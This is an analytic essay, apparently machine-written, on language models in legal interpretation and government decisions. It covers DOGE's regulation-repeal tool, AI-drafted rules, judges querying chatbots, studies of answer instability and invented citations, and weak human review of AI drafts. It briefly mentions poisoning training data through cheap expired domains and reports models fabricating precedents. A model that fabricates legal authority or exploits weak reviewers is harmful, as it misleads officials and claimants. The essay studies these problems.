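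## Legal interpretation by language models: government uses and controlled tests

A Nevada referee can compare the argument in a drafted ruling with the hearing she attended. In many other legal uses, a language model produces only a label for a text, such as "eligible", "covered" or "not required by statute". Officials leave the interpretation to the system when they work from the label without going back to the text.

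Suppose a law allows a housing agency to set "reasonable" safety standards for rented homes, and the agency requires a smoke alarm in every bedroom. An official asks a model whether the law requires this rule. A lawyer would say that the law permits the rule but does not require it. If the model can choose only between "required" and "not required", it will probably pick the second, and whoever chose those labels will have determined more of the answer than the model. The rule will then go on a list of regulations that the law does not require, which a reader could easily mistake for a list of rules the agency had no authority to make.

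### Choosing regulations to repeal

DOGE staff used ChatGPT to classify humanities grants in spring 2025, and later that year DOGE planned to sort federal regulations in a similar way. beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* quotes a Washington Post report on a DOGE presentation dated 1 July, which described a tool that would analyse roughly 200,000 regulations, find those "no longer required by law" and mark about half for elimination. According to a longer excerpt of the report in Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, agencies were to spend five months working through the tool's suggestions and finish by 20 January 2026.

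The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) tried the tool first. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes internal records about SweetREX, which seems to be the same tool or a version of it. SweetREX would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers would review the suggestions, and agency staff would make the final decision. But under the instructions, the proposed eliminations were "the default case", and staff who disagreed were to enter a reason in a spreadsheet, while those who accepted a deletion did not have to explain why.

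The instructions also mixed law with policy, targeting both provisions that might exceed the statute and "unnecessary burdens". Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) adds that DOGE programmed the tool to find rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited business innovation or used race-based classifications. A government may repeal a lawful rule because it dislikes the cost, provided it follows the proper procedure and gives reasons, but labelling the rule as outside the statute makes that policy choice look legally required.

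According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, DOGE based the legal case for these repeals partly on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. It requires courts to judge for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority, instead of deferring to the agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The decision does not identify which regulations are invalid, so applying it to a particular rule takes the kind of legal work the tool was supposed to save. One HUD employee told the Post that in a couple of places the tool had misread the text and wrongly concluded that it fell outside the statute, though this account does not establish how often such errors happen.

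Checking 100,000 proposed repeals at half an hour each would have taken about 67 lawyers working full time for five months. At a working day each, which seems more realistic for a repeal that someone may challenge in court, it would have taken more than 900. DOGE also estimated that the tool would cut the time for reviewing 100,000 public comments from 36 hours to 2.4. That is less than a tenth of a second per comment, so staff would be checking the tool's summary rather than the comments. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that even 36 hours was unrealistic, because such reviews often took weeks.

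It is unclear whether HUD repealed any rule because of the tool. The department's public inventory of AI uses does not list it, and a source who knew the records told FedScoop that the government's published rules would not show the tool's influence either. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) says the Treasury has since reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. It also says the administration is trying to do "more" with less. The administration itself chose the goal of eliminating half of all regulations and the deadline, the anniversary of an inauguration, without an outside emergency requiring either.

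### Drafting new rules

The US Department of Transportation plans to have a language model write rules. ProPublica reported that a presenter at a December 2025 demonstration told more than 100 staff that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. In January 2026, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, "We want good enough." He said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and a complete proposal should be ready for White House review within 30 days.

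The stated reason was speed, and nobody seems to have cited an emergency. The department was short of staff, and much of the shortage came from the administration's own cuts. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Trump returned to office.

In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a formal proposal but seemed to lack the text of the regulation. Staff recalled the presenter saying that most of a preamble is "word salad." But agencies use the preamble to explain how they read the statute and why they prefer this rule to the alternatives, and courts look there when they decide whether the agency reasoned properly. A preamble drafted by a model therefore contains a proposed legal interpretation, even if a person has already decided what the rule should do.

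By January 2026 the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule but had not published it. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a federal effort, and one called the claim marketing. In April, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* still described the drafting as a plan.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, report that AI wrote the entire text of a 2023 ordinance in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and that the French government built a model to help parliament deal with amendments. They do not connect either case to a crisis.

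### Judges who ask what words mean

US courts often read a law or contract as an ordinary English speaker would. In 2024, federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" when he had to consider whether the word, as used in an insurance policy, covered installing an in-ground trampoline. A later case depended on whether "physically restrained" could describe someone threatened with a gun, and he asked language models for the phrase's ordinary meaning.

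The judge in the trampoline case, quoted in *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), thought language models could predict how people generally use a word because they train on everything from novels to comment threads. He wanted better evidence of meaning and had no backlog to clear. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* notes that the model's answer did not determine the outcome of the case. Schneier and Sanders also describe a Colombian judge who used AI to help make a ruling in 2023 and a District of Columbia appeals court that consulted ChatGPT about common knowledge in 2025. Judges may have no duty to disclose such use, so the known cases are probably an undercount.

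Newsom's supporters point out that the alternatives to language models are poor. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) argues that judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another, and that they lack the time and money to survey the public. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports proponents' claims that models approximate the majority's reading, limit judges' discretion and cost very little. It objects that asking a model for the ordinary meaning assumes there is a single correct one.

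### The same appeal for judges, students and a model

The best-known comparison of a model with judges builds on an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. They gave 31 US federal judges an appeal in a simulated war crimes case, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision. Each judge decided one of the four versions. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decisions against the two defendants differed by 45%, even though the defendant's character was legally irrelevant. Researchers later gave the case to 91 law students, who followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was.

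In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the appeal to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which decided like the students. It followed precedent over 90% of the time, compared with 85% for students, according to Tech.co's *Study*. Posner and Saran tried to make it decide more like a judge, for instance by telling it to consider sympathy, but it kept dismissing sympathy as legally irrelevant.

Legal scholars call this formalism, meaning that the written rule decides the case. It has advantages for someone like Irene Walsh, whose benefit should not depend on whether an examiner likes her. Posner and Saran see it as a weakness. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they edited, they argue that experienced judges recognise when strictly following precedent would be unjust. They doubt that courts should often apply rules without such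 judgement.

The experiment does not show who decided correctly. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, so a decision-maker who follows it nine times out of ten may be giving it too much weight. The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character and instead discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, as published opinions do. A model that learns law from published opinions learns how judges justify their decisions, which can differ from how they reach them. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner called these justifications the "official story" of law.

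Later experiments also make the contrast less clear. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law mattered. Spamann (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, tested 299 judges from seven countries and found no effect of precedent. The evidence that judges pay limited attention to precedent in these experiments therefore seems stronger than the evidence that they respond to sympathy.

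Posner's lecture also described a newer test, in which judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors of fact or law, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. This is good evidence for using models where a rule is definite and the facts are agreed. Walsh's claim meets neither condition, because "good cause" requires judgement and the hotel's account contradicts hers.

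### Nine ways to ask a question

A model can treat every claimant alike only if incidental features of the question do not change its answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested the leading models of 2024 on 500 hard questions from real cases. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the models sometimes named a different winner when asked exactly the same question again.

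Other researchers tested whether rewording a legal question changes a model's answer. Purushothama and colleagues report that Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and found that answers varied considerably with the wording across models, and that Brandon Waldon and colleagues could easily change a model's answer with small edits. Purushothama and colleagues then ran a larger test with 138 invented insurance disputes, 15 models and nine ways of asking whether the policy covered the loss. One version asked for "yes or no" and another for "no or yes", while others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. All nine wordings produced the same answer in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

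That result is less serious than it sounds, partly because some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that somebody is not covered. Several of the models were also small, and one dated from 2019. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But the order of the options also affected the answers. Across all the models, the less common answer appeared in 39% of combinations when "covered" was listed first and in 24% when it was listed second.

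Someone who wants a particular answer from GPT-4 can still often get it by rewording the question. In 133 of the 138 disputes, at least one of the nine wordings produced the opposite answer. Judges can already search a limited number of dictionaries for a convenient definition, but they can reword a question without limit. An interested party might also influence the model itself. A speaker at a Harvard Law School panel cited research suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data by buying expired web domains for as little as $60.

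These scores are dated, and current models may be steadier. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, cite research in which larger models and those trained to reason were harder to persuade. They also explain that complete steadiness would be a fault, because a fair hearing requires a decision-maker who might change their mind after hearing the other side, though not simply because one side has the better advocate. A model that gave the same answer with or without Walsh's text message would be consistent, but its consistency would not help her.

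### Consistent and wrong

Critics say that a consistent answer may still be a wrong interpretation, and the insurance test supports them. When asked with the plain yes-or-no wording, three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes. Their answers were perfectly consistent but evidently did not depend on the facts. Robodebt's income averaging was also consistent, and it too produced wrong results.

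GPT-4 did better, predicting the majority view of ordinary people in 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% is a favourable estimate, since it uses the question wording that worked best for GPT-4 and a cut-off that the researchers set after seeing the human answers. In one dispute, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered her, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) is more optimistic and cites several recent studies in which models closely reproduced people's answers to legal questions.

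Agreement between models can also be misleading. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro grade legal reasoning about European human rights cases. When judging how comprehensive the reasoning was, the models agreed with one another much more than three human graders did (0.41 versus 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet each model's grades matched the human consensus only weakly. This may be partly because the human graders barely agreed with one another, which left little consensus to match. Still, an agency that used a second model to check the first could easily mistake a tendency shared by both models for evidence that the first was right.

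The same study found that the quality of a model's reasoning was essentially unrelated to whether it predicted the court's decision. Polish judges saw a related problem in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), in which three models attempted the qualifying exam for a national appeals body. One judge said of a model's written ruling that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models would probably score higher than these 2025 models, but better writing would not make a wrong ruling easier to spot.

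### Law without precedent

Emergencies produce new laws that courts have not yet interpreted. When Congress created its pandemic unemployment programme in 2020, there were no rulings on it, and models trained before then had no information about it. An agency can give a model the text of a new statute, but it cannot supply rulings that don't exist. Officials have the same difficulty, but they can say that a question is open and ask a lawyer. A model's usefulness in the first weeks of an emergency therefore depends partly on whether its output identifies open questions and recommends that a lawyer review them.

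In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested in October whether current models would recognize when none of the offered answers was correct. Each of 5,314 questions contained an excerpt from a US court opinion that cited an earlier case, and the model had to choose which of five options stated what the earlier case had decided. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct option with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". The six chatbot-style models still chose one of the case options in 38% to 86% of those questions. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had answered 88% of the original questions correctly, so a high score on ordinary questions does not guarantee that a model will be cautious.

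Demir also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the questions that had no correct option, but it also declined to answer 26% of the questions that had one. If an agency had 1,000 questions, 300 of them without a precedent, Gemini would supply about 113 false precedents at these rates and Jev about 90. Jev would also send staff about 183 answerable questions, compared with fewer than 56 for Gemini. Requiring one of the probability models to agree before accepting Gemini's answer halved the number of wrong citations.

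The evidence is indirect, because recognising a missing citation is easier than deciding what a new law means. Demir also used inexpensive models with little time to reason. More capable models might be more careful, but this is uncertain. He cites research in which training models to reason sometimes made them less likely to abstain from answering, and a finding that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

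### Cheap answers and expensive checks

Language models are cheap to use. Demir paid 66 cents per 1,000 questions for Gemini and less than seven cents for some other models. At Gemini's rate, asking one question about each of 200,000 regulations would cost about $132. If longer texts made each question cost a hundred times as much, the total would still be about $13,000. Having a few hundred lawyers review the results for five months would cost many millions. Cost is therefore no longer a reason to avoid asking about every regulation at once, but finding out which answers are wrong is as expensive as before.

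The argument about access is harder to test. Before deciding whether to appeal, Walsh could ask a free chatbot what "good cause" means and learn that she should look for written evidence of what her manager said. That could matter a lot to someone who cannot afford a lawyer. But none of these experiments measured whether people in her position do better with such help, and courts have seen some of the problems it can cause. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933, somebody cited a real authority for something it did not support. Both lawyers and people representing themselves filed documents with these errors, and court staff had to check them.

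### Who writes the question

Critics also argue that writing a prompt is already an act of interpretation. Government practice supports this more clearly than the experiments do. Many rules will fail if a model is asked whether the statute requires them, but would pass if it were asked whether the statute permits them. DOGE's question about humanities grants had a similar effect. The choice of model can matter too. Rizner, who works for a legal software company, calls that choice "an exercise of legal judgment" because models differ in how they treat breach of contract.

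The framing of a question also affects how people answer it, and a supervisor's memo can influence a hundred examiners. But an examiner who finds the memo's test absurd can say so, and different examiners will interpret it slightly differently. A single prompt applies the same reading to every text, which increases both the benefit of a good reading and the harm of a bad one.

It also makes the reading easy to inspect, if the agency discloses it. An agency could publish its question and the permitted answers before acting on the results, and report how many answers change under other reasonable wordings of the question. HUD's instructions instead became public through records requests by Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group. The group also sued HUD and three other agencies for documents about the use of AI in deregulation.

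## Experiments on officials who review machine recommendations

Governments that automate decisions usually promise that a person will check the results. Nevada's referees must sign the rulings that the state's tool drafts, and HUD planned to have lawyers review each proposed repeal. The protection this offers depends on how many of the system's mistakes the reviewers catch. Researchers have tried to measure this, mostly with invented cases.

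### How many errors reviewers must catch

Suppose a benefits office uses a tool to draft 1,000 decisions, and 100 of the drafts are wrong. Officials working alone would have made 50 mistakes in the same cases. If reviewers catch 60% of the tool's errors, 40 remain, so the tool helps. If hurried reviewers catch only 30%, 70 remain, so the tool does harm, even though the software and the rule requiring a signature are the same.

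If a share d of drafts is wrong and officials alone get a share h of cases wrong, the tool reduces errors only if reviewers catch more than

1 − h/d = 1 − 0.05/0.10 = 50%.

Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct drafts. If they wrongly change 2% of the 900 correct drafts, they add 18 errors, which raises even the careful reviewers' total from 40 errors to 58.

But a crisis would also rush officials who work alone. If they made 80 errors under the same pressure, the tool, with 70, would still be the better choice. Comparing hurried reviewers with unhurried officials is fair only if the agency could give its officials more time, for instance by hiring staff or letting claimants wait.

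### Predictions about teachers

The best-known experiments on this question in public administration come from Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three studies in the Netherlands, participants made a hypothetical personnel decision about schoolteachers. They saw a prediction of performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. If people defer to machines in particular, participants should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert.

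Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to an algorithm's advice than to a human expert's. They found no such automation bias in three studies, the first with 605 participants, the second with 904, and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants could still have trusted both the algorithm and the expert too much, as long as they trusted them equally. The results suggest that replacing an expert adviser with a program may not make officials more deferential. They are weaker evidence about offices where officials used to reach their own view and now start from a program's draft.

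The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

An average catch rate can hide this problem. Suppose the 100 wrong drafts are all refusals, split equally between two ethnic groups. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors against one group and 50% of those against the other, they catch 60% overall. But 15 people in the first group lose money they are owed, compared with 25 in the second.

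The civil servants showed no selective adherence. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the scandal's effect from other differences between the civil servants and the earlier participants. If the explanation is right, their alertness could fade as officials forget the scandal or retire.

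### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Evidence on language models is closer to Irene Walsh's situation. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

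The control group got 49% of the questions right, while participants with a chatbot averaged 70%. Even the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised accuracy by eight percentage points. The effect of individual mistakes was less reassuring. The researchers compared the share of correct answers in each condition for 35 questions that sometimes appeared with a wrong suggestion.

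| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

Many caseworkers who would have answered an easy question correctly gave up the right answer when the chatbot contradicted them. These figures also imply how good a chatbot has to be before it helps. If it is right with probability q on easy questions, caseworkers using it do better than those working alone when

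85.4q + 29.7(1 − q) > 75, that is, when q is above about 81%.

On hard questions the same calculation gives only 17%, because caseworkers working alone did little better than guessing. An agency might therefore do best to offer the tool only for unfamiliar problems. The 81% is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy, and a real chatbot would probably make fewer mistakes on those. The chatbot that inspired the study scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions and 76% on a sample it had to answer in its own words.

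Checking good advice less than bad advice makes sense only if people can tell the two apart, and the caseworkers could not. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they reported following about 70% of its suggestions regardless of how accurate it was. They also ignored correct suggestions, and still got 35% of the hard questions wrong when the chatbot was always right.

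*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and lay participants on a tutoring task. When the AI system's label was wrong, lay participants were wrong 75.5% of the time and tutors 66%. Expertise helped, but tutors still got only about a third of these cases right. In both experiments, reviewers' accuracy when the system was wrong was closer to the hurried office's 30% than to the careful office's 60%. This comparison is loose because some participants would have been wrong without any advice.

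Written explanations may make errors harder to catch. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied on an AI's predictions more when a language model explained them, and much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs repeating, but a refusal letter to Walsh would come with this kind of explanation.

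Automation bias seems weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find it used experts on realistic tasks. The caseworkers fall in between, because they had an average of four years' experience but said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. They were also asked not to consult manuals or search engines, which they could do on the job.

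### Reviewing in a hurry

Experiments that vary the time available come closest to crisis conditions, and the most precise result comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had 28 participants assess pathology cases with and without time pressure. The average weight they gave to an AI's advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. At those averages, a participant whose own estimate was 20 and who saw an AI estimate of 40 would answer 29.6 without time pressure and 30.8 with it. The shift is small in absolute terms, but it is about half the standard deviation between participants. More experienced participants gave the advice less weight.

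Giving advice more weight is harmful only when the advice is worse than the person's own judgement, so this result does not give a catch rate. It does agree with *Offloading Score* (2026), a study of programmers that cites seven earlier papers for the claim that time pressure makes people rely more on tools. Workload may have a similar effect. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about.

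The timing of a recommendation also seems to matter. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes one study in which people under time pressure tended to stay with a recommendation they had seen at the start. In another, people decided before seeing the recommendation, and those with less time were less likely to change their minds. Hurried people may therefore keep whichever answer came first. Most drafting tools show the draft first. An agency could ask examiners to decide before opening the draft, but they would then have to read the whole file, and the tool would save little time.

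The effort needed to correct a machine affects reviewers even when they have no deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. HUD's instructions similarly required extra work from staff who wanted to keep a regulation.

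### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, but a nominal signature from an official is enough to comply. Others require that officials keep their discretion, but officials often override the system badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. US judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, with harsher results for Black defendants. A third group demands "meaningful" oversight and relies on remedies such as explanations, which can increase trust in wrong advice.

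Green's more original claim is that if reviewers cannot correct a flawed system, promising review makes the system easier to adopt without making it safer. Green also argues that review shifts blame for mistakes from the agency leaders who chose the software and the workload to the examiner who signed the letter.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges cannot benefit from it without being influenced by it.

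*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that human review reassures people. In two experiments, 7,651 participants considered decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. They thought human judges were fairer than algorithms, but in at least some settings the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation. Participants may have been right to value a human decision-maker for reasons other than accuracy. Even so, an agency could make its decisions seem fairer by adding a reviewer who catches almost none of the algorithm's errors.

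Green's argument is weakest where it moves from "reviewers often fail" to "review does not protect people". Michigan's fraud findings, for instance, were wrong about half as often when staff had played some part. Green himself cites a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined cases in which a technical fault had given families the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They were trained workers making real decisions, with other information about each family.

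### Designing a better review

The Allegheny result suggests that reviewers do better when they have independent evidence to compare with the output. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites research in which people relied less on automation when they expected to answer for their decisions. An agency could arrange for both by showing the examiner the hotel's letter and Walsh's text message alongside the draft, and by requiring a short reason, with a page number, whether the examiner accepts or rejects the draft.

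The case for training is weaker. Green cites findings that automation bias persists even after training and instructions to verify the system's output. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges in 118 courts to receive an AI assistant with specific training, the assistant with general training, or general training alone. Judges who received the assistant and specific training were more likely to adopt it and used it more. Greater use is valuable in a country with fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, 2.26 million pending cases at the end of 2024. But it is not evidence of better checking, and training that makes judges comfortable with a tool could also make them less suspicious of it.

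Gosciak and colleagues suggest that telling reviewers how accurate the tool is might help, since the caseworkers did not know. They also suggest quoting the rules word for word so that a caseworker can check the answer. They are more doubtful about general warnings, which could make people distrust correct suggestions as well.

Another option is to plant errors in the queue, as some airport X-ray machines do by adding images of fictional weapons to scans of real bags. A manager would put altered drafts among the genuine ones, record which ones reviewers caught, and remove the rest before any letter went out. Reviewers would have a reason to stay alert because the queue would always contain some errors. It is uncertain how well this would work with benefit decisions, where an error may be a missing document or a strained reading of the law rather than a visible object.

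Green does not want governments to remove people from decisions, so better review could be consistent with his position. He proposes that an agency justify its choice of algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be evidence of this kind. If reviewers in the benefits office caught 30%, Green's procedure would give the agency a reason to reject the tool or allow more time for review.

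### From one session to a year of work

Most of these experiments were short. The caseworkers answered 45 questions in one sitting, taking a median of about 37 seconds per question with a chatbot and 38 without. Examiners on the job may have more time, but they also return to the same queue every day, and their managers may raise their targets.

The stakes in these experiments are also lower than in real decisions, because nobody loses a benefit. It is unclear whether higher stakes would make people more careful. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found no significant difference in how appropriately people relied on an AI when the researchers raised the stakes. If anything, participants with more at stake tended to defer more to wrong advice.

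The largest gap in the evidence is how human review changes over months and years. The prediction is that reviewers become less thorough, as an examiner might after seeing hundreds of good drafts and gradually ceasing to open the files. The caseworker study offers only a hint of this. Participants who had agreed with the chatbot more often were slightly more likely to agree again, but their rate of agreement did not rise over the session.

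By contrast, Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers in a longer trial of the same chatbot, a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, tended to use it less as time went on. However, they could choose whether to ask it anything. An examiner who receives a draft with every case has no such choice, so her reliance could grow even if she dislikes the tool.

An agency could measure changes in the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting 100 errors among its drafts in the first month and another 100 a year later. With samples of that size, a fall from 60% to 30% would be far too large to be due to chance. At ten minutes per draft, reviewers would spend about 17 hours on each round.

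## Surveys and counts: how common delegation is, what the public accepts and what gets cancelled

People often cite a 2023 OECD survey to show how many governments use AI. In that survey, about 70% of countries used AI in their internal processes and a third used it in making policy. *Governing with AI*, a 2026 policy brief by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, presents these figures as current, but the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) has newer ones.

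| Where governments use AI | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 of 33 countries (70%) | 31 of 36 countries (86%) |
| Public services | 22 of 33 (67%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Policymaking | 11 of 33 (33%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Oversight and accountability | Not measured | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Only the later survey includes Greece, Slovakia and Switzerland. Even if all three use AI in internal processes, the number of users among the original 33 countries must have grown by at least five. The number of countries using AI in policymaking rose by only two, so the three additions could account for the whole increase. Neither survey includes the United States or Germany. The OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re‑usable Data Index* dates the policies covered by the newer figures to 2023 and 2024, so those figures are less current than they appear.

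### What a country's "yes" means

Each country counts once, whether it has one chatbot or a thousand systems, and the software may not decide anything. Britain's Parlex, one of the OECD's examples, only searches what members of parliament have said on a subject. A Korean system drafts invitations to bid for public contracts. Brazil's Alice is closer to delegation because it strongly influences which contracts auditors examine, though the auditors still judge those contracts themselves. In 2023 it scanned nearly 191,000 public purchases and triggered 203 audits, about one for every 940 purchases.

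Of the countries, 64% use language models or other generative systems for at least one purpose. The most common purpose is helping staff draft and search (56%), while 42% of countries use them to write reports or summaries that inform decisions. The OECD describes this pattern as cautious, which is fair if officials check the summaries against the files.

How often officials follow a system's output is a better guide to how much authority it has in practice, though a high rate may only mean that the system is usually right. Régis and colleagues report that Spanish police followed an automated system's risk score in gender-based violence cases 95% of the time.

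### The American inventory

US agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the growth at 69%, which implies about 2,140 uses in 2024. The two sources apparently start from different versions of the 2024 inventory.

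NASA accounts for a good deal of the growth. FedScoop reports that the agency listed 425 uses, an increase of about 2,260%, which implies about 18 the year before. Without NASA, the total would have risen about 83% instead of 105%. The Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the growth probably reflects both greater use of AI and better reporting, as well as NASA's increase.

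Many of the listed systems are not yet in use. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 that agencies have deployed or piloted, almost exactly half of the total. FedScoop reports that most are still in pilots or earlier stages.

The inventory also omits some important systems. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use certain kinds of off-the-shelf commercial AI without listing each use. They must still list each "high-impact" use, the kind most likely to involve real delegation, but FedScoop found that agencies differ widely in how they disclose these uses. Brookings notes that the inventories leave out AI that DOGE deployed. The best national count of government AI therefore probably omits the Veterans Affairs contract tool and the ChatGPT list of humanities grants,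 although they are among the best-documented American systems.

### A target of one half

In 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a much larger plan, to move 50% of government "sectors, services, and operations" to agentic AI within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Agentic systems carry out a series of steps by themselves instead of answering one question at a time. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* says the systems are meant for "autonomous execution and decision-making". If the government means this literally, it aims to go well beyond having AI write drafts for an official to sign.

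It is unclear what would count as reaching the target. Suppose a ministry has ten services, and licence renewal makes up 90% of its transactions. Automating only that service would cover 10% of services and 90% of transactions. Automating five of the others would meet a target of half the services while covering less than 10% of transactions. A list of running systems, with the share of decisions that officials change, would be much better evidence than either percentage.

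The stated aim is a government that is "faster, more responsive, and more impactful". A rich state can want that even when it has enough money and staff, so crises may have little to do with some of the most ambitious delegation now planned.

### Did crises raise the numbers?

None of these counts isolates the effect of fiscal stress or COVID-19 on adoption. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* names both as reasons why governments turned to digital tools or AI, but it does so as background and doesn't test the claim. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, also observe that agencies often adopt automated systems while they face cuts. Since cuts have been common for years, agencies that adopted nothing may have faced them too.

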